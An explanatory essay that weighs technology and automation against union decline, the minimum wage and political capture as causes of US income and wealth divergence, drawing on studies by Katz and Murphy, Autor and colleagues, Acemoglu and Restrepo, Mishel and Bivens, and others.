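# Technology or political capture: what drove the K-shaped economy, and what that implies for AI

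## What a K-shaped economy is and what has to be explained

In a K-shaped economy, the incomes, wealth or spending of better-off households rise while those of the rest stagnate or fall, so a chart of the two groups looks like the arms of a K. Commentators mostly use the phrase for the United States since the pandemic, but the underlying divergence began around 1980, and other rich countries share it to a lesser degree. Economists disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to technology, above all automation. Others attribute it to changes in the institutions that set pay, profits and taxes, such as unions, the minimum wage and tax law, and many of them add that wealthy interests organised to bring those changes about. A forecast of who will gain from artificial intelligence depends a good deal on what drove the earlier divergence.

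### From a recovery to a long divergence

Forecasters have long named recoveries after the shape of their graphs: V for a quick rebound, U for a slow one, L for none. On 17 April 2020 an anonymous Twitter user called Ivan the K asked why nobody was talking about a K recovery, in which some things would bounce back and others would not. *Sadly, One Letter Perfectly Captures the Recovery* (2020), a Bloomberg column, reprinted the tweet that September and reported finding no earlier use of the term. Peter Atwater, who teaches economics at William & Mary, then spread it. According to *Economist behind K-shaped economy sees a ‘sea of despair’* (Rogelberg, 2025), Atwater was contrasting office staff, who could work from home in 2020, with service workers, who either lost their jobs or had to keep turning up.

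At that stage, people used the K to describe the pandemic's effects, often on industries more than households. Clark (2020), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, used it to mean that technology firms and some retailers would thrive while other sectors stayed in freefall. By the end of September the term had reached the presidential campaign, with the Trump administration forecasting a V-shaped recovery and Joe Biden a K-shaped one (Marketplace, *Why do economists compare recessions to letters of the alphabet?*, 2020).

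The phrase came back in 2025 with a wider meaning. Mark Zandi, chief economist of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics, says in *Economists agree* (Rogelberg, Roytburg and Lichtenberg, 2026) that the pattern started in the Reagan years, when the median worker's pay stopped keeping pace with productivity and labour's share of national income began to fall. The phrase now covers both a spending gap a few years old and a pay gap more than forty years old. These need not have the same cause, since a rise in share prices after 2022 cannot explain wages in 1985. Nor does the decline of unions in the 1980s explain why spending diverged in 2023 and not in 2018.

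### The two arms since 2023

Zandi (July 2026) estimated in *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* that consumer spending had grown about 2% a year after inflation over the previous three years. Growth was close to 4% a year for the top 20% of households by income and close to zero for the other 80%. On these figures, the lower arm of the K is flat rather than falling.

The New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026) reports a milder version of the same result using different data, from a market-research panel of 200,000 respondents. Only households earning more than $125,000 consistently increased their real retail spending after January 2023. From 2018 to early 2022, spending mostly grew faster among lower-income groups. The result depends heavily on the starting date and the treatment of prices. Horwich's *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (2026) looked at the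 same panel from 2020 onwards without adjusting for inflation, and found that spending grew 29% among low-income households and 36% among high-income ones, a trend he calls subtle at best.

Wealth explains more of the recent gap than wages do. The New York Fed's companion post, *Explaining the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), reports that the real net worth of the top 1% by income grew by more than 25% from early 2023, while that of the middle 40% grew by less than 10%. Prices also rose faster for poorer households because they buy a different mix of goods. Wages did not consistently grow faster for higher earners, and in parts of 2023 and 2024 they grew fastest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers.

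The best-known number in the whole discussion is Zandi's estimate that the top 10% of households by income made 49% of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Nobody observed that spending directly. Moody's takes the disposable income of each group, uses Federal Reserve data on asset holdings and on flows of money into assets to estimate how much the group saved, and counts whatever is left:

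spending = disposable income − saving

Any error on the right-hand side carries over in full to the spending estimate. If the method overstates the top tenth's income by $100 billion, it also overstates their spending by $100 billion. The method did have an error of this kind, because it calculated income shares before subtracting taxes. In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang at the Dallas Fed subtracted each household's taxes first, which lowers the share of high earners because they pay more tax. Moody's then adopted the correction, and its figure for 2025 was 45.8% (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

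Critics find even that implausible. Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, points out that the top tenth receive perhaps half of all income before tax but only 30% to 37% after taxes and government transfers. They also save more of it than others do, so their share of spending should be lower still. The official accounts fit Levy's range. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* gives the top tenth 36% of disposable income, the highest share since the series began in 2000. A group with 36% of the income can do 46% of the spending only if it spends well beyond its income. People whose stocks have soared could do that, since the official measure of income leaves out capital gains, but it would have to happen on an enormous scale.

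The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official household survey has the opposite problem of understating the top's share. It attributes just 22.9% of spending in 2024 to the top tenth, slightly less than in 2014. Respondents forget purchases, and the richest are the most reluctant to talk about their money. Hoham and Yang note that the top fifth receive about 47% of income in this survey and 60% in the Federal Reserve's, which covers affluent households better. The Bureau's experimental series, *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures*, scales the survey up to match national spending and still gives the top tenth only 25.7% in 2023, about the same as in 2000. But it takes its distribution from the same survey, so it is not much of an independent check. The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) also finds no K-shaped divergence in spending shares, and puts the top fifth at a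 steady 40% of consumption for 25 years.

Zandi insists only on the rise, not the level, and calls the rise significant and consistent over 30 to 35 years. The Dallas rework is probably the most useful evidence here because someone else produced it using nearly his method. It shows the top fifth's share of spending rising from 53% in the 1990s to 57% in the years from 2020 to mid-2025. The increase is real but modest, and most of the concentration was already there in the 1990s.

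It is unclear whether the K is still widening. In June 2026 Zandi called it "firmly intact" (Fortune, 2026). Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared it over, according to PBS News' *Bessent said the K-shaped economy ‘is over.’ Here’s what financial experts say* (2026). That same week, *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reported data supporting Bessent's claim, along with economists' warning that poorer households may be keeping up by borrowing. Income growth in 2025 did not form a clear K either. Official estimates cited by Equitable Growth (2026) put real growth at 1.5% for the bottom fifth, 2.7% for the middle three fifths and 2% for the top fifth.

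### Five gaps

The longer divergence is easier to establish, but it is not a single thing. At least five separate facts need explaining.

The college premium is the gap between the average pay of workers with and without a college degree. A second gap is between middle and low pay, which economists usually measure by comparing the median worker with the one at the 10th percentile, whose wage exceeds that of only a tenth of workers. A third is between the top 1% and everyone else, including other well-paid people. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest goes to owners of capital. It can fall even if pay among workers does not become more unequal. Wealth is what households own minus what they owe, and wealth gaps can widen through changes in share and house prices even if nobody's wage changes.

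Even within wages, no single gap can represent the others. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, calculate that between 1979 and 2019 real annual wages rose 345% for the top 0.1% of US earners, 160% for the top 1% and 26% for the bottom 90%. Hourly pay rose 63% at the 95th percentile, 15% at the median and 3% at the 10th. A theory of why employers pay graduates more might explain why pay grew faster at the 95th percentile than at the median. It does little to explain why pay grew faster still for the top 0.1%, because most people in that group and at the 95th percentile went to college.

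The gaps also opened at different times. A later run of the same wage series, in the Economic Policy Institute's *Wage inequality fell in 2023 amid a strong labor market*, uses a different price index, which raises the totals for 1979 to 2019 to 364%, 180% and 37%. Its dollar figures make it possible to split the period:

| Growth in real annual wages | 1979–2000 | 2000–2019 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
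| Bottom 90% | 15.6% | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| 90th–99th percentile | 48.3% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Top 1% | 148.2% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| Top 0.1% | 348.1% | 3.6% | −2.2% |

Nearly all of the rapid growth in top wages came before 2000. After that, wages grew fastest among well-paid workers below the very top, and the bottom 90% gained more in percentage terms than the top 1%. Starting in 2000 somewhat understates later growth at the top, because that year was a stock-market peak and the series counts stock options as wages once executives cash them in, but starting from the next peak, in 2007, gives the same order. Mishel and Bivens find that pay at the median and at the 10th percentile has grown at similar rates since the late 1980s, so most of the widening between middle and low pay happened in a single decade. That widening has since partly reversed, with real hourly wages growing 15.3% at the 10th percentile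 and 5.8% at the median from 2019 to 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Wage growth for the low-paid then stalled in 2025, according to the institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*.

The top can keep pulling away even when its wage growth slows, because wages leave out dividends, business profits and capital gains. From 2019 to 2024, wage growth sped up for the bottom 90% of households and slowed for the top 10%. The top 10%'s share of total income still rose by 0.4 percentage points, because their interest and dividends grew by nearly 4% a year, according to Equitable Growth. Economists disagree about how much the income share of the top 1% has risen since 1980. The recent trend in wealth is clearer. The top 1% of households held 31.7% of wealth in late 2025, the most since Federal Reserve records began in 1989, according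 to The Independent's *The gap between America’s wealthiest and everyday citizens is the biggest* (2026). Zandi estimates that US stocks gained about $40 trillion in value in four years, partly because of enthusiasm for AI companies, and that the top 10% by income own about 90% of them.

A cause that explains one of these facts may explain another poorly. For example, a cause that has operated steadily since 1980 does not easily explain why the middle-to-low gap stopped widening after a decade, or why top wages levelled off after two decades.

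### Technology, institutions and capture

According to the technological explanation, inequality rose because new technology changed which workers employers need, or how many. If software lets one accountant do the work of three clerks, firms compete for accountants and let clerks go, so accountants' pay rises and clerks' pay falls without any change in the law. According to the institutional explanation, inequality rose because the laws, organisations and policies that set pay, profits and taxes changed. A clerk may do the same work on the same machine as before but earn less because a union no longer bargains for them or because the minimum wage is worth less.

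Political capture is a proposed explanation for why institutions changed. It means that a wealthy or organised few bend policy towards their own interests, through lobbying, campaign money or control of what legislators get to decide. Mishel and Bivens hold both the institutional view and the capture view, arguing that policymakers actively sought to hold down wages on behalf of those with the most wealth and power. But the claims that inequality rose, that institutions raised it, and that capture changed those institutions each need their own evidence. Inequality could have risen without institutions raising it, and institutions could have raised it after changing for reasons other than capture.

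To test either of the causal claims, economists need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had one cause not changed. Suppose a warehouse pays its packers $12 an hour and its supervisors $20. Twenty years later, after adjusting for inflation, the packers get $10 and the supervisors $22, so the gap has grown from $8 to $12. Over those years, the state's minimum wage lost value to inflation. In a neighbouring state, the minimum kept up with prices, and a similar warehouse there pays $12 and $22, a gap of $10. The comparison suggests that the eroded minimum accounts for $2 of the $4 increase, provided the two states were otherwise alike. It would also mislead if the second warehouse had laid off half its packers, because a comparison of wages leaves out people without jobs.

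If the estimate is right, it shows that an institution mattered, but not whether capture was the reason. Congress sets the federal minimum wage in dollars, and the amount does not rise automatically with prices. At 4% inflation, a fixed minimum loses about a third of its purchasing power in ten years without any vote. Political scientists call it policy drift when a rule's effect changes because nobody updates it. The minimum wage could have drifted for several reasons. Legislators may have been deadlocked or busy with other things. Voters may have cared less about the minimum wage than before, or elected people who opposed raising it. Economists may have advised against raising it in good faith. Mishel and Bivens write that the profession came to see minimum wages as an inefficient friction in the labour market, and that economists were often the keenest advocates of policies that weakened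 them. Or employers' lobbyists may have kept an increase off the agenda, which would be capture but would look much like deadlock from outside.

The packer's wage is the same in all of these cases. They differ in whether Congress would have raised the minimum wage without the lobbying and campaign money. This is a second counterfactual, separate from the one about the warehouse, and even very good wage data cannot settle it.

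## The case for technology: skill demand and automation

Economists first built the technological explanation around the college premium, the extra pay that college graduates earn over high-school graduates. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used 25 years of the US government's Current Population Survey, with about 1.4 million workers, to follow 320 groups defined by sex, schooling and experience. Among people in their first five years of work, college graduates earned 61% more than high-school graduates in 1969, 44% more in 1979 and 82% more in 1987. Any technological explanation had to account for both the fall and the rise, because the premium should not fall for a decade if new technology steadily favours graduates.

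Their explanation was that employers' demand for graduates grew steadily, while the number of graduates grew quickly in the 1970s and slowly in the 1980s. Economists often call this a race between education and technology.

### The race as an equation

The model treats the workforce as two kinds of labour, college and high-school, that can partly stand in for each other. If each kind earns what it adds to output, then

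ln(college wage ÷ high-school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(college labour ÷ high-school labour)]

The left side is the college premium in natural logarithms. The last term is the supply of college labour relative to high-school labour. D is demand, which includes everything that makes employers want more college labour at given wages. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. When σ is large, a small change in relative pay makes them switch, so extra graduates barely lower the premium.

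In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) estimate the elasticity of substitution between college and non-college labour (σ) at about 1.62, using US data for 1914 to 2017. At that value, if relative demand for college labour (D) is unchanged, a 10% rise in its relative supply lowers the relative wage of graduates by about 6%.

In Autor and colleagues' figures, the log premium rose by 0.072 a decade from 1979 to 2017, while log relative supply rose by 0.213. The equation implies that demand grew by 0.213 + 1.62 × 0.072, or about 0.33 a decade. From 1939 to 1979, the premium fell by 0.022 a decade and supply grew by 0.31, which implies demand growth of about 0.27. Demand growth therefore sped up after 1979, but supply growth slowed by more. Autor and colleagues attribute 62% of the premium's shift from falling to rising to slower supply growth and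 38% to faster demand growth.

Graduates earned about 49% more than high-school workers in 1979 and 96% more in 2017. According to the equation, the 2017 premium would have been only about 56% if the supply of graduates had kept growing at its earlier pace and demand had grown as it did. Technology alone therefore doesn't explain the rise, most of which came from slower growth in education. Americans born between 1876 and 1951 gained about 0.8 years of schooling per decade of birth, while those born between 1951 and 1966 gained almost none.

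Most users of the model read D as mainly skill-biased technical change, meaning technology that raises the productivity of educated workers more than that of others. But D is the trend that remains after accounting for supply, not a measurement of any technology, so it could include the effect of weaker unions. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the smooth trend does not fit the 1940s, the late 1970s or the early 1980s, and they attribute the first two exceptions largely to unions, tight labour markets and government action on wages. Other economists have added the minimum wage to the equation for this reason.

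The best evidence that D reflects technology comes from firms' hiring. Katz and Murphy found that most of the shift in demand towards skilled workers happened within detailed industries, so jobs moving from factories to offices cannot explain most of it. Autor and colleagues found that individual firms hired a larger share of educated workers even as those workers became more expensive. If weaker unions had only made high-school labour cheaper, firms should have used more of it.

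### Where the equation runs into trouble

From the early 1990s the premium grew more slowly than the model would have predicted with its trend fitted to the 1980s and extended. An extra year of college raised hourly pay by about 7.6% in 1980, 12.6% in 2000 and 14.1% in 2017. Supply was also growing slowly, so the model can fit these numbers only if the growth of D slowed. Mishel and Bivens calculate from the same estimates that demand for graduates grew 46% more slowly in 1999–2017 than in 1979–1999.

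Growth in demand for skill apparently slowed just as computers and the internet spread through workplaces, which Autor and colleagues call puzzling. They suggest that a model with only two kinds of worker may not capture what these technologies did.

Falling pay is also hard to explain this way. The real weekly wages of men with a high-school education and up to five years' experience fell by nearly a fifth between 1979 and 1987, according to Katz and Murphy. Technology that only makes graduates more productive should also raise the pay of the people who work alongside them, though by less. To lower their pay, it would have to take something away from them, such as tasks they used to do.

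### Tasks and the cheapest producer

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, start from tasks instead of skills. Making anything requires many tasks, such as welding a seam or entering an order, and either a machine or some group of workers can do each one. Firms assign each task to whichever can do it at the lowest cost. If a clerk earns $20 an hour and enters ten orders an hour, each order costs $2. The firm keeps the clerk on the task when software costs $2.10 per order, but switches to software when the price falls to $1.40, saving 30% per order.

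Task displacement is the share of a group's tasks that machines or software take over in this way. It pushes the group's pay down, because the same number of workers now compete for fewer tasks. Automation also makes production cheaper, and the extra output raises demand for every task that people still do. Holding the number of workers fixed and leaving aside where the displaced go next, the model gives

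percentage change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth of output − the group's task displacement)

where λ measures how easily one task can substitute for another in production. Take λ = 1 and suppose that output grows by 20%. Clerks who lose 30% of their tasks see their pay fall by 10%, and accountants who lose 5% see theirs rise by 15%. Nobody needs to have become more skilled. Output growth is the same for both groups, so the gap between them depends only on their displacement.

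Better tools affect relative pay differently from automation. If a new drill halves the time a job takes, the builder gets twice as much done per hour, but each job needs half as many hours of building. At λ = 1 these two effects cancel exactly, so the builder's pay relative to other people's does not change. The older model focuses mostly on technology that raises productivity in this way.

### Measuring displacement

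Nobody keeps a record of which tasks machines have taken from whom, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it. They divide American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They set out the formula in their *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (2022). For each of 49 industries they multiply three numbers, and then they add up the results:

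displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (the group's specialisation in routine jobs there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share)

When machines take over tasks, an industry's labour share falls because income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of the machines. Routine jobs are the 30% of occupations that score highest on an index of repetitive, rule-bound work. Suppose a group of workers earns half its pay in car plants, where the labour share fell by 40%, and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs there as the average worker. If the labour share did not fall in the other industries where the group works, its displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 40%, or 30%.

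The raw pattern is striking. Sorted by displacement, the groups fared as follows between 1980 and 2016:

| Fifth of workers, by displacement | Average displacement | Change in real hourly pay | Change in employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 points |
| Second | 15.5% | +5.9% | −0.8 points |
| Middle | 21.0% | +3.1% | −3.7 points |
| Fourth | 25.0% | −5.1% | −8.7 points |
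| Highest | 28.9% | −12.0% | −16.2 points |

About 87% of the least displaced had a college or postgraduate degree. Nearly all of the most displaced were men, and almost none had a degree. Pay and employment fell together for the most displaced, which suggests weaker demand for their work rather than an oversupply of people willing to do it.

In regressions across the 500 groups, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure over four decades. It also accounts for most of the changes that schooling seemed to explain. In a regression that controls for changes in labour supply but not displacement, graduates' pay grew about 45% more than that of otherwise similar high-school graduates. When they add displacement, the difference disappears. On this evidence, the graduate premium grew mainly because machines took over work that people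 without degrees used to do, and much less because computers made graduates more valuable.

A percentage of this kind can exceed 100%, because the regressions allow other influences to push the opposite way. In one version for women alone, it reaches 130%. The figure also depends on how labour shares respond to changes in wages and capital costs. In the most demanding version of the test, displacement accounts for 87% of the variation if labour and capital are fairly poor substitutes but only 30% if they are fairly good ones. With ordinary controls, it accounts for around 50% in both cases.

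### Wider effects, and a small gain in productivity

A comparison between groups cannot show what happened to average pay, because anything that raises every group's pay equally cancels out. It also leaves out what displaced workers do next. A machinist who loses work to a robot may take a warehouse job and hold down pay there. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects and estimate them from how much groups overlap in occupation, industry, and age and education. Ripple effects shift some of the loss from the groups hit first to the workers they now compete with, which narrows the pay gaps between them.

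When the model includes shifts between industries and competition between displaced workers and other groups, automation accounts for 47% of the changes in the wage structure. Without that competition, the figure would be about twice as large. In the model, automation raises the college premium by 21%, which is about 80% of the actual rise, and lowers real pay by 8% for men who did not finish high school. Average pay rises by 5%, and output per person rises by 21%, largely because firms install far more machinery.

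Productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by only 3.4% in total over the 36 years. A technology can change pay a lot and still raise productivity this little, because a worker loses the whole task when a machine does it slightly more cheaply, while the economy gains only the difference in cost. An article on Robohub calls this "so-so automation" and gives self-checkout machines and call-centre systems as examples.

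The 3.4% productivity gain mostly reflects an assumption about cost savings, though. In the model, the gain is roughly labour's share of income, times average displacement, times the cost saving on each automated task, which is assumed to be 30%. With a labour share of about two thirds and displacement of 17%, the product is 3.4%. If the saving is 50% instead, the gain rises to 5.7%, but the share of wage changes that automation explains only falls from 47% to 45%, so the result about inequality does not depend much on this assumption.

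### Could something else have lowered labour shares?

Labour's share can fall without any new machines. Suppose a firm spends $80 on labour and $20 on equipment and sells its product for $100, so labour's share is 80%. If its rivals disappear and it raises the price to $125, labour's share drops to 64%. The displacement formula would count this drop as automation, although only the markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, rose.

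To separate automation from other causes of falling labour shares, Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly measure automation directly. They measure each industry's adoption of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software, and count only the part of the fall in labour shares that these three predict. Together they explain 45% of the variation in labour-share changes across industries, so the method discards more than half of that variation. Displacement measured this way still correlates with wages about as strongly as displacement based on the whole fall. The method assumes that industries that automated more did not also raise their markups for unrelated reasons. As a separate check, Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract estimated markup growth from each industry's labour-share decline before calculating displacement.

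Another test uses differences between jobs in the same industry. A higher markup lowers labour's share across the whole firm, whereas software that processes invoices threatens the invoice clerk but not the engineer. The test therefore controls separately for how much a group of workers was employed in industries with falling labour shares and for how much routine work it did in any industry. Doing routine work in those particular industries still predicts lower pay. Displacement also keeps its explanatory power after allowing for a separate effect on workers in the lowest-paid third of jobs, which would not be expected if employers had simply squeezed their weakest workers.

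Acemoglu and Restrepo also test rival explanations. For 49 industries, they add imported components, Chinese competition, sales concentration, markups and union decline to the three technology measures, one at a time. None of these five factors has an effect clearly different from zero, and none raises the share of variation explained above 47%. In the wage regressions, they score each group of workers on its exposure to these changes, based on the industries where it earned its pay. They report that controlling for market power and union decline does not affect the link between displacement and pay.

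The industry test supports the union explanation more than that summary suggests. Union decline goes with a lower labour share, as institutional economists would expect, but the estimate is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.26, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one about three times as large. Adding unions cuts the part that technology explains from 45% to 40%. The effect of robots is then no longer clearly different from zero, although the effects of machinery and software still are. Imprecise estimates are unsurprising with only 49 industries. Car plants were heavily unionised and also bought a lot of robots, so the data cannot separate the two effects very well.

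Such controls also cannot show whether the automation would have happened anyway. A firm has more reason to replace a worker whose union has won high pay, a possibility that a 2026 study of worker rents examines. In that case, bargaining power helped cause the automation, and a regression that splits the credit between them wrongly treats them as separate causes.

### Did automation stop mattering after 1995?

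The most direct challenge comes from Mishel and Bivens, who assign automation no effect on median pay after 1995. They rely partly on the slowdown in demand for graduates. The pay gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew by 0.76 log points a year from 1979 to 2000 (a log point is close to one percent) and by 1.00 a year from 2000 to 2019. Over the same two periods, the growth of the college premium fell by 87%, to 0.13 log points a year, so the premium cannot explain why the gap grew faster. Real wages for graduates also did not rise between 2000 and 2014, as we would expect them to if graduates were in short supply.

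Mishel and Bivens also attack a later version of the theory, job polarisation, in which computers take over routine work in the middle of the pay scale, such as bookkeeping, while jobs grow at the top and the bottom. They reply that employment stopped following this pattern around 1999. Even before then, the occupations that gained employment in a given decade were not the ones whose relative pay rose. If employers' demand drove both employment and pay, the two should have moved together.

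All this is strong evidence against the college premium as the main cause of rising inequality since 2000, and the economists who developed the race model largely agree. Autor and colleagues find that higher returns to schooling account for 75% of the increase in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 38% from 2000 to 2017. Claiming that the premium had no effect goes much further, and demand for graduates was still growing after 1999, at a little over half its former pace. Mishel and Bivens argue that growing demand is not enough to raise inequality, since automation widens pay gaps only when it outpaces the growth of schooling, and it had been going on for a long time before 1979 without widening them.

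That argument works better against the race model than against the task model. If displacement lowers a group's pay directly, machinists' pay can fall behind even if technology isn't accelerating and the premium for a degree isn't rising. Mishel and Bivens published in May 2021, before *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* appeared in print, and criticized the two older accounts.

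Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the effects of displacement separately before and after 2000, which comes close to testing whether automation faded as a cause of pay differences, though they do not present the estimates as a reply to that claim. Displacement explains 27% to 42% of the variation in groups' pay before 2000 and 48% to 55% after it. In the later period, an extra point of displacement is associated with roughly 1.1 to 1.2 points less wage growth, and the estimates are fairly precise. On these figures, automation's role did not fade.

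Two things weaken the result. The split uses only the displacement measure that takes falling labour shares at face value, so rising markups after 2000 could be distorting the result. And in the most demanding version that holds the effects of the control variables constant across both periods, displacement explains just 21% of the variation, and its effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

The two sides are also explaining different things. Mishel and Bivens try to explain why the median worker's hourly pay and benefits grew 43 percentage points less than productivity between 1979 and 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups did better than others. In their model, output grows much faster than average pay, so automation could account for part of the shortfall, but they give no estimate for the median worker after 1995. Given the later-period results, automation probably had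 some effect, but its size remains uncertain.

### Pay between groups and nothing else

Acemoglu says in the Robohub article that automation accounts for "50 to 70 percent of the changes or variation between group inequality". News reports often shorten this to "automation caused most of the rise in inequality", which is a broader claim. Between-group inequality means differences in average pay between groups such as white American-born women in their forties with a degree and men of the same age without one. Much inequality lies within such groups. Katz and Murphy found that sex, schooling and experience together accounted for only about a third of the differences in pay among workers. If half of a rise in inequality were between groups and automation caused 60% of that half, it would have caused 30% of the whole rise.

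The omission matters more for recent decades. Autor and colleagues report that the largest part of the increase in wage inequality this century came from widening gaps among college graduates, while inequality among workers without degrees barely changed. The task model can explain why the wage gap between graduates as a group and machinists grew, but it was not built to explain growing gaps among people with the same degree.

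It explains even less about the top 1%. A group average combines the pay of a chief executive and a schoolteacher if they match on age, sex, race and education. The least displaced fifth of workers gained about 27% in real hourly pay over 36 years, a small fraction of what the top 1% gained over a similar period. Survey data can also hide the very top because the government caps the highest earnings it reports. Katz and Murphy had to assign everyone above the cap earnings of 1.45 times its value.

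The study does not cover wealth. Automation probably raised some firms' profits, but how much of that gain the owners kept depends on share prices, competition and taxes, which a regression of hourly pay cannot measure.

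## Unions and the minimum wage

Between 1979 and 2017, the share of American workers in jobs with union-negotiated pay fell from 34% to 13% among men and from 18% to 12% among women. The federal minimum wage lost more than a quarter of its purchasing power in the 1980s. Both institutions narrow pay gaps, so their decline could have widened the gaps even without new technology. Economists who favour the technological explanation accept part of this. In *Beyond the Race Between Education and Technology*, Katz grants unions and the minimum wage "key roles" beside schooling and the demand for skill. Economists disagree about how much of the widening these institutions explain, and for which workers.

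### How each one narrows pay gaps

A union contract usually raises pay most for the workers who would otherwise earn least. Suppose a factory would pay its labourers $14 an hour and its technicians $30, and a union negotiates $20 and $31. The gap shrinks from $16 to $11, and if the union disappears, the labourers' pay falls back. A non-union factory nearby may pay its own labourers $18 to give them less reason to vote for a union, which economists call the threat effect. It might also pay $18 because its labourers could otherwise leave for the unionised factory. In either case, union decline lowers the pay of people who never belonged to a union.

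A minimum wage directly raises the pay of anyone earning less than it. It can also raise wages that are already somewhat above it, which economists call a spillover. A shift leader who earned a dollar more than new recruits will expect to keep some of that lead when the recruits get a raise. A higher minimum may also put the least productive employers out of business, and their workers then move to firms that pay better.

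Few people earn the minimum wage itself, so it cannot explain much about pay in the middle unless it has spillovers, meaning effects on the wages of people who earn more than the minimum.

### Building a counterfactual wage distribution

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, asked what the whole distribution of US wages would have been in 1988 if unions and the minimum wage had kept their 1979 strength. To simulate 1979 union strength, they changed the weight given to each worker in the 1988 survey.

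Their illustration uses men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience. Unions covered 47% of these men in 1979 and 35% in 1988. To restore the 1979 share, each union man in the 1988 sample counts as 0.47 ÷ 0.35, or 1.34 men, and each non-union man as 0.53 ÷ 0.65, or 0.82. Everyone keeps their 1988 wage. If, for example, 10% of the union men and 30% of the others earned less than $5, then 23% of all the men would fall below $5 in the actual sample and 20.6% in the reweighted one. The difference of 2.4 points would be the estimated effect of union decline at that wage. Repeating the calculation at every other wage gives the full counterfactual distribution. For the whole workforce, DiNardo and colleagues first estimated each worker's chance of union coverage in both years, given schooling, experience, industry, occupation and other traits, and used those estimates to set the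 weights.

To estimate the effect of the minimum wage, they replaced the part of the 1988 wage distribution at or below the real value of the 1979 minimum with the same part of the 1979 distribution, rescaled to hold the same number of people. This assumes that a higher minimum would not have changed any wage above it, that nobody would have lost a job, and that the pattern of pay at or below the minimum depends only on the minimum's real value.

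The table gives their breakdown of the rise in the standard deviation of log wages, a measure of how widely pay is spread, between 1979 and 1988:

| Share of the rise due to | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 25% | 30% |
| Unions | 14% | 3% |
| Workers' other characteristics | 14% | 26% |
| Supply and demand | 22% | 19% |
| Unexplained | 24% | 21% |

The bottom row includes any skill-biased technical change within industries, so the table does not rule out a large role for it. The results also depend slightly on the order of the steps. If supply and demand come first, the minimum wage explains less, because with 1979 demand fewer unskilled workers would have earned so little that the minimum affected them. The union share for men then rises to 21%, and unions and the minimum wage together still explain about 38%.

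The years from 1973 to 1979 are a more demanding test of the method because the real minimum wage and union coverage both rose, which should have reduced inequality. The minimum wage accounts for 35% of the fall in the spread of men's pay, and unions for 26%.

The minimum-wage result is more fragile than it appears in the table. The minimum in 1979 was $2.90, but DiNardo and colleagues made their cut at $3.00 because an unusual number of workers reported earning exactly that. With the cut at $2.90, the minimum wage's share drops from 25% to 10% for men and from 30% to 15% for women. Those workers may really have earned $3.00, as a small spillover from the minimum wage, or they may have rounded up when interviewed. Later researchers have faced the same uncertainty.

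### Putting the spillovers in

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, extended the analysis to 2017 and dropped the assumption of no spillovers. They divided the wage scale into 58 narrow bands and estimated the probability that a worker earns more than the wage at each boundary. That probability depends on the worker's traits, state and year, the boundary's distance from the minimum wage, and union coverage in the worker's industry and state.

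A minimum wage produces a sharp spike in the wage distribution at the minimum and a smaller bulge just above it. Fortin and colleagues assume that everything else shifts the distribution smoothly, so they can attribute the spike and the bulge to the minimum wage. They then redraw the distribution using an earlier year's minimum wage and union coverage.

By these estimates, unions and the minimum wage account for 53% of the growth in the standard deviation of log wages among men from 1979 to 2017, and 28% among women. The union effect is smaller for women mostly because their union coverage fell much less than men's.

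Unions matter most for the gap between well-paid men and men in the middle. In 1979 a man at the 90th percentile earned 1.8 times as much as the median man, and by 2017 he earned about 2.5 times as much. In log points, the gap grew as follows:

| Period | Rise in men's 90–50 gap | Due to unions directly | Due to unions with spillovers | Union share with spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1988 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 52% |
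| 1988–2000 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 41% |
| 2000–2017 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 1979–2017 | 33.0 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 37% |

Over the whole period, counting spillovers raises the share of the wage gap's growth attributed to union decline from 20% to nearly 40%. But that share shrinks in each successive period, because men's union coverage had less room to fall. The gap grew by about as much from 2000 to 2017 as from 1979 to 1988, though over nearly twice as many years, and four fifths of the later growth needs another explanation.

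The minimum wage barely affects the gap between the 90th percentile and the median. It affects the gap between the median and the 10th percentile, and the timing fits well, since that gap widened in the 1980s while the minimum wage was losing value and has not widened since. Changes in the minimum wage and unions together account for 101% of the widening among men between 1979 and 1988 and 74% among women.

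Union spillovers are hard to measure because nobody can observe a threat to unionise, so Fortin and colleagues use union coverage in the same industry and state as a proxy. Where coverage is one percentage point higher, non-union workers earn 0.11% to 0.15% more. This link may not be causal, since a slump in Michigan's factories, for example, could both shrink unions and lower everybody's pay.

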